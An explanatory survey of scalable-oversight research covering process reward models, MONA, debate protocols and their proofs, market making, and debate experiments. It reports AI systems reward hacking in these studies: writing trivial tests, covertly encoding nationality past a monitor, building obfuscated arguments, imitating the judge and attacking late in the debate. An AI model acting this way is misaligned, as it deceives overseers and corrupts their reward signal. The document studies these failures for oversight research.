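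DeepSeek lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because models label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a trained scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a model earns high reward for behaviour its designers don't want, and retraining the scorer to keep up requires more computation. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished answers, and does not claim they can never work in training.

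*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble with several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, including using a language model as judge. None gave a useful signal at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets, and a reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference. Finer feedback is still needed, though. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that a model may produce thousands of tokens before it receives any reward, and that the first error can be almost anywhere among them.

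One response is to label steps automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several systems that do this by Monte Carlo estimation, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This removes the need for human labellers, but as with judging only the final result, an invalid step can score well if it leads to the right answer. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 would get a perfect score, because every attempt from there ends in 1/4. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) accordingly distinguishes the type of reward model from the type of supervision, since a model that scores steps need not be trained on step labels.

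Work on step-level rewards has continued into 2026. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026), for example, credits steps by comparing them with a path the model writes after seeing the correct chain of reasoning. Such methods may produce better reasoners, but an overseer who has neither an answer key nor a reference solution can't use them.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against process supervision as a method of oversight, because it came in subjects where a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that rewarding outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs are more worrying, because steps are probably even harder to define and judge in subjects where no program can check the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats as an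 open question whether process supervision learned on mathematics carries over to finding errors in medicine, law or biology.

### MONA: removing the reward for long schemes

Even a perfect label for each step may not prevent reward hacking if several steps that look innocent produce a bad result together. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when at least two of the steps are necessary and none is sufficient alone. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means training ignores the rewards for later steps.

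In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards:

r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

The factor γ, at most 1, makes distant rewards count less. MONA replaces the total with r^I_i + r^A_i, where r^I_i is the immediate reward and r^A_i is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

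Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and is rewarded for their correctness, then writes the program and is rewarded for the fraction of those tests it passes. Say thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes only 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA uses only the first reward when training the agent to write tests. That reward is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests trivial, even if the overseer never thought of this trick.

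Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent wrote ten tests per problem, and a fixed copy of the model scored them for correctness but not how much they covered. Ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured rewards, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards but better programs.

In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more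 negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as an agent could without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the wording, probably because the model already tended not to mention it before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can pass hidden information between steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused them to hide it.

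The third experiment used a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent did not.

In both language-model experiments, the ordinary agents learned the schemes even though they received the same step rewards as the MONA agents. Step-level feedback alone was therefore not enough, and training also had to stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Approval also had to be based on forecasts rather than observed outcomes. When the team instead calculated approval in the loan task from the outcome of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to encode nationality.

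### What MONA costs

An agent that earns approval only for plans its overseer can appreciate won't learn brilliant plans whose value the overseer can't see. The MONA paper gives the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent, and MONA would be unlikely to find one like it.

The loss depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal strategy if the approval perfectly reflects the value of acting optimally afterwards. If the approval reflects the value of continuing as a given expert would, MONA does at least as well as that expert. With noisier forecasts, the agent in the grid world had to optimise over more steps to perform well, which made the camera trick more likely. In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing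 systems, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step. An agent can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than its overseer.

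### When judging steps is enough

Process supervision assumes that an overseer can judge a step without working through the whole task. This assumption can fail even in elementary mathematics. In one of OpenAI's problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up as they started. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, one per colour. The process reward model accepted this count, but there are ten ways, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice gave him. A step can also be correct without leading towards the answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may not account for whether an unfinished solution is heading towards the right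 answer.

The written steps must also be the ones that produced the result. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that what it writes need not represent that reasoning, especially where the model might deceive. Training a model to write readable solutions makes its steps easier to judge but doesn't guarantee that it relied on them. In the loan experiment, the monitor could read everything the agent wrote, but the agent still used its wording to pass on information that the monitor missed.

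Finally, the overseer has to know which steps are worth taking. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring their power consumption and area, but approving each design decision requires detailed expert knowledge. The overseer's foresight matters even more in MONA, because observed results can't correct a bad forecast during training. A more capable forecaster helps only if it predicts what the overseer wants. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick. Uesato and colleagues expect process supervision to be competitive in general only if people's understanding improves, through training and better tools or through methods such as iterated amplification and debate.

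## Debate between two AI systems: the rules and what has been proved

Process supervision requires the overseer to check every step, and a long piece of work may have thousands. Debate adds an opposing AI system to find the one step worth checking, and the overseer judges the debate.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the game these rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
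2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Because the game is zero-sum, developers can train both sides by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. If people don't have time to judge every debate, a reward model can predict most of their verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running the debate.

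Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt certain after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. If the Alaska debater switches to Hawaii, it loses, because its opponent only had to show that Bali is better than Alaska.

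The full case for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, usually far too large for a person to read. A debate follows a single path through this tree. If both sides argue well, the path covers the points most likely to change the outcome, and the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate professional Go moves can still learn which of two players is probably better by watching them play each other.

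The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will lose to one who exposes the lie. The game should then settle into an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither gains by changing its strategy. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

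### Ten halvings and one check

Suppose one debater defends the report of 1,024 claims and the other challenges it. The challenger names the half that contains the false claim. The defender then has to defend those 512 claims, and the challenger again names the half that contains the false one. After ten halvings one claim is left, and the judge checks only that claim.

If the report contains a false claim and the challenger knows which one it is, the debate ends at that claim. The judge, whose checks are wrong 2% of the time, then rejects the report with 98% probability. If every claim is true, every path ends at a true claim, and the judge accepts the report with the same probability. With ten random checks, the overseer could hardly tell the two reports apart, and checking every claim once produced about 20 false alarms.

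This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If all judges reject the same two true claims in every thousand, a sound report contains about two such claims on average. A dishonest challenger who knows the judges' weaknesses can lead every debate to one of these claims. Random checks would rarely reach them, but a debate opponent has a reason to look for them.

### What a limited judge could decide

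Irving and colleagues also studied an idealised version of the game, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and a program H replaces the human judge. H has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

Without any debaters, H can answer the questions in P. With one debater, who supplies a solution x for H to check, it can answer those in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the first debater wins when

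∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x that survives every possible reply y to the question q. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play leads to the correct answer.

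There are about 1.3 × 10^30 numbers below 2^100, far too many to test, but a judge can settle a debate about how many of them are prime by doing some addition and testing one number. The defender states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and the challenger names it. The debaters then repeat this with the half the challenger named. After 100 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

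Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because they don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limited computing power doesn't have to limit what the debaters can learn. But it assumes that the challenger can always tell which half is wrong, no matter how hard that is to work out.

### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can also avoid defeat by being vague. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, using physics debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean the tub overflows. If it includes the air, an increase would make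 the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged, and the opponent had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let debaters cross-examine each other. A debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose whichever meaning became convenient later. If the copy always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

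In the idealised game, cross-examination raises the limit on what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. In a debate about a computation whose intermediate states are too large to write down, a dishonest debater can describe the midpoint so loosely that one reading fits the first half of the computation and another fits the second. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask separate copies of its opponent about single bits of that state. The dishonest debater must then either commit to a complete state from the start or contradict itself.

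This result again assumes unlimited debaters. It also assumes that each knows everything the other knows, so that the honest one can predict the copies' answers. The second assumption is plausible if both debaters are copies of one model, but then a dishonest debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent and consistent with its own copies, although all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game therefore has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

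### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious problem appears when the debaters' abilities are limited. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many steps that nobody, including the honest debater, can efficiently find the faulty one.

An example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have factors, although nobody knows what they are. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that it is not prime. The dishonest debater answers that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X, and therefore no factors at all. One of these two statements must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one, for one range after another, could find the factors.

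A similar construction works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements like A, which gives four claims with one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which one either.

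A challenger that knows F is false but can't find the fault has to guess which half contains it at each halving. Its chance of reaching the false claim after ten halvings is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so in nearly every debate the judge checks a true claim and accepts a false report. A capable challenger might be able to check all 1,024 claims, but thirty halvings produce more than a billion.

The judge also can't take a challenger's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about any long, honest argument. The two cases look almost identical, since every step the judge checks in the honest argument is true, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. With RSA-2048, the honest debater could perhaps explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find factors proves little. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable way to tell the arguments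 apart in their physics questions. An expert may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a strange way but be unable to justify this to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, whose solutions are short enough to write down and easy enough for a judge using some randomness to check. Conclusions outside this class might be correct, and an expert might have good reasons to believe them, but the debate wouldn't establish that. Barnes and Christiano would still trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a mistake, or if only many mistakes could overturn it. Later proofs develop both options.

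### Doubly-efficient debate

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write their complete arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. This works if the arguments are short enough to write down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) built a protocol on a similar restriction and proved results about it. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

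One debater writes out a long piece of reasoning that careful human analysis could, in principle, check step by step, and the other looks for a wrong step. Both debaters have to predict what a person would say about each step, which they can learn to do from their training data. The human judge checks only a constant number of steps, however long the reasoning is. For a long legal contract, a rater might therefore read only a few sentences.

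Brown-Cohen and colleagues require two guarantees. A debater defending a correct answer must win with probability at least c, whatever its opponent does, and one defending a wrong answer must win with probability at most s, whatever it does. Here c is above one half and s is below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, where human judgements don't vary, debating a computation with T steps and memory S takes the debaters about T log T steps and the judge about S log T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove results for human judgements that vary at random, and for cases where the AI system must find the solution itself.

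The protocol needs two competing AI systems because it treats human judgement as a black box, which gives answers but cannot be inspected. In an ordinary interactive proof, a single prover answers a judge's questions, and it can convince the judge of the correct answer to any PSPACE problem that has a precise mathematical definition. That theorem fails if the problem depends on a black box.

In the report example, the challenger would predict the overseer's verdict on all 1,024 claims and point to the false one, so the overseer would have to check only that claim. This defeats the obfuscated argument, but only if the challenger has enough computing time to go through every claim, and polynomial time can still be very long. If the number of steps grows with the fifth power of a question's length, a question of 100 words takes ten billion steps. An AI system may also reach its conclusion by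 a short route that people can't follow, while the version they can follow is too long for it to write out.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the debaters to go through the whole argument. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says this avoids obfuscated arguments if the problem can be split in a stable way, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't change the answer.

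The paper also describes two weaknesses in the protocol's guarantees. The protocol rewards honesty on average over a range of questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply can depend on the strategy in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn.

Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors about the subclaims, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate continues on this subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

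For example, suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and that the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of these 66 don't support it, so a challenger who picks one of them at random has at least a 26% chance of finding an error, even without knowing where the errors are. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error could overturn it, and the chance of finding an error may be as low as 2%. The protocol lets the challenger reject such a fragile argument.

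The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, the challenger gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the challenger picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, it finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ.

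If an argument has d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. An argument with three levels, in which each claim has 99 subclaims, has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4, one debate still exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 190 debates have a 95% chance of exposing it. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

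An honest defender must still be able to answer all the subclaims correctly and must find an argument that isn't too sensitive. If a true claim has only fragile arguments for it, its defender loses. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being correct.

The report of 1,024 claims is fragile in this way because one false claim makes the whole report false. Each halving has a ρ of 2, so with ten levels, a single debate again has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false report. Catching one with a probability of 95% would take about 3,070 debates, which is more work than checking every claim once.

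No better protocol of this kind exists. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reaching the correct verdict with 95% probability takes at least 0.9 × ρ^d checks. For the report, this is about 922. The figure includes checks that the challenger makes by predicting human judgement, so doubly-efficient debate also needs at least this many, though it moves nearly all of them from the judge to the challenger. The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box and that each check is separate from the others. A protocol that needs fewer checks would have to use more information about how people judge, or perhaps exploit the defender's limits.

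### Learning from a judge's verdicts

These proofs all show that winning strategies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that certifying answers, which means checking that they are correct, is only half of the problem, because scalable oversight also has to teach a model to give correct answers. They think learning matters more than raw computing power, because even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP or PSPACE, and its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world.

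In this model, questions arrive one after another. A proposer answers each question, a responder argues against the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never learn the true answers. They also don't know exactly how the judge decides. They know only a set of possible judges, each of which implies its own set of correct answers. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

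In this model, the usual reward for winning can fail to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The first leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the responder says, while the second leads the judge to repeat the responder's answer. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder agrees with that answer, the judge approves it, so the proposer has no reason to change and stays wrong forever.

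The responder's reward does not prevent this if developers judge responders by their worst-case losses. A perfect proposer would beat any responder, so a responder that always agrees does as well as any other. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided, known as regret. This teaches the responder to object, and the expected number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5, however often the question is repeated.

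Even with this, cooperating debaters can learn better than opposed ones. In another constructed example, opposed debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should also explore training with cooperating debaters.

These examples are small and deliberately awkward, so they are weak evidence that cooperation would work better in practice. The cooperating debaters in the proofs share the goal of making few mistakes, and they keep track of every possible judge consistent with the verdicts so far. Developers can't directly reward a model for avoiding mistakes they can't see, and ordinary training doesn't involve tracking the possible judges. The examples do show that training on a game can produce wrong answers even when the game's solution is right.

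Lechner and colleagues prove a more troubling result about faulty judges. They construct problems where the best possible learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k × d if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each question, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. An overseer who is right 98% of the time may therefore train a model that is right much less often.

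### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two opponents with a forecaster and an arguer. The forecaster predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. The arguer earns a reward for statements that move the forecast in either direction. They take turns until the arguer can no longer move the forecast much, and the forecaster is then trained on the person's final belief.

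If the forecaster at first expects the overseer to accept the 1,024-claim report, the arguer can earn a reward by pointing out the false claim. After enough training, the forecast should already account for such objections, and a misleading argument earns the arguer no reward if the forecaster expects a convincing rebuttal. As in debate, this still depends on somebody finding the fault. An obfuscated argument that nobody can rebut would change the overseer's belief, and a good forecaster would predict that change.

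### What debate needs from the debaters and the judge

Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than constructing one that survives, given equally strong debaters and a good enough judge. Obfuscated arguments show that equal strength isn't sufficient, because it's possible that neither debater knows where the flaw is. Later proofs replace the equal-strength assumption with more specific requirements. The honest side can beat a much stronger liar in doubly-efficient debate if it can go through the whole argument, and in Li and colleagues' protocol if the argument is robust.

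Equal strength also doesn't protect against errors that both debaters share. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to accept any claim on which the two sides agree. If both debaters are copies of a model that holds a false belief, neither will challenge it.

The judge may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof of several thousand pages in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether one object is unique, given that two others are unique and together determine it. A judge who doesn't know what these objects are can still follow the inference.

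The outcome of a debate is less clear when the judge already believes something false. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether it fits their beliefs, not by whether its logic is valid. A debate that follows only one line of argument may also rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, choosing those less prone to this bias, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. They also expect debaters to learn to influence the bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen.

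## Debate between two AI systems: what the experiments found

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Results since 2022 depend heavily on what the judge lacks and what researchers compare debate with.

### What debate has to beat

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer to a judge, who can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. In their version, the researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF, where the overseer also sees one system's work and hears no opponent.

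Assigning the answers can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose a model would pick the correct answer 80% of the time, and the judge believes whatever the consultant argues. The judge will be right 80% of the time if the consultant chooses its own answer, but only 50% of the time if the researchers assign it. Some later studies therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers.

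Debate also has to produce more accurate verdicts than the judge reaches alone. If the judge would have reached the same verdicts without hearing any arguments, outperforming consultancy only shows that debate misleads the judge less than consultancy does.

As in other sandwiching tests, the results also depend on whether the judge lacks information or reasoning ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can learn from any genuine quotation, even if the arguments around it are poor. A judge who can see the whole problem benefits only if a debater points out something the judge overlooked or couldn't work out.

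### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between people about stories from the QuALITY dataset did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let people who had read the story debate at greater length and quote from it. Judges who hadn't read it were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The benefit did not appear when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

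*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results with language models as debaters, again using a story hidden from the judges. Model judges were 76% accurate with debate, compared with 48% when they answered without help, and human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

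These gains shrink when the judge can read everything the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge alone. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than exposing bad reasoning.

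None of these studies trained the debaters, although the original proposal was to do so. A 2023 study that tried training them found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success. They again hid the story from the judge. They also assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers, which is the main thing debate is meant to teach.

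### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used neither hidden text nor assigned answers. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then acts as judge, reading the problem, the solution and the arguments and labeling the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

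The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two classes, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a class is high only if the judge finds most of the solutions in that class and rarely includes others. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

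| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
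| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because consultancy improved. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a model for a wrong answer teaches it to repeat that answer.

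Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. The difference in this ability, measured in macro-F1, is called the critic-judge gap. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the pairs that gained nothing, the gap was close to zero or slightly negative, and the judges did less of their own checking when they had a critic's response. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

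Every debater in the table was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but the critiques from some of them still didn't help the overseer. An overseer gains nothing from a critic's skill at checking if the overseer could have checked the solution equally well.

Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The team's explanation has also shifted. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post that Elasky and colleagues updated in June, says that debate helps once the judge exceeds a threshold of ability, whereas the paper says that the judge's raw ability does not predict the result. A threshold fits the programming pairs, where the judge that benefited was the one that solved the most problems alone. But the judges that benefited on the puzzles solved far fewer, ability is hard to compare across such different tasks,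 and five pairs are too few to settle which explanation is right.

Letting the proposer and critic reply to each other had no measurable benefit. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This makes sense for a program that fails on a particular input, because the critic can name the input in one message and the judge can work through it. The result provides little evidence about arguments that debaters must break down over many turns before a judge can check anything.

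The critics had not been trained to win, which more seriously limits what the experiment shows about debate as a contest. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have obtained nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. The judge is needed when the critic might have a reason to mislead. The experiment shows that judges can make good use of a competent critic, but it does not show what happens when the critic is trained only to win.

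### Training debaters on the verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human rater of RLHF with a model. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both sides. As Alice, it solved a competition mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

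The researchers compared this with training Alice alone on the judge's votes and with training her on the answer key. They also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Alice's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that imitated the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

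With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held at its peak of 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or about 45%. The stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The evidence for the higher peak comes from four debate runs and three runs without Bob. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate was better at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since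 Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and her accuracy still did not collapse afterwards.

The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them, so by late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early experiments with no length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

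Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, mostly before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did with consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

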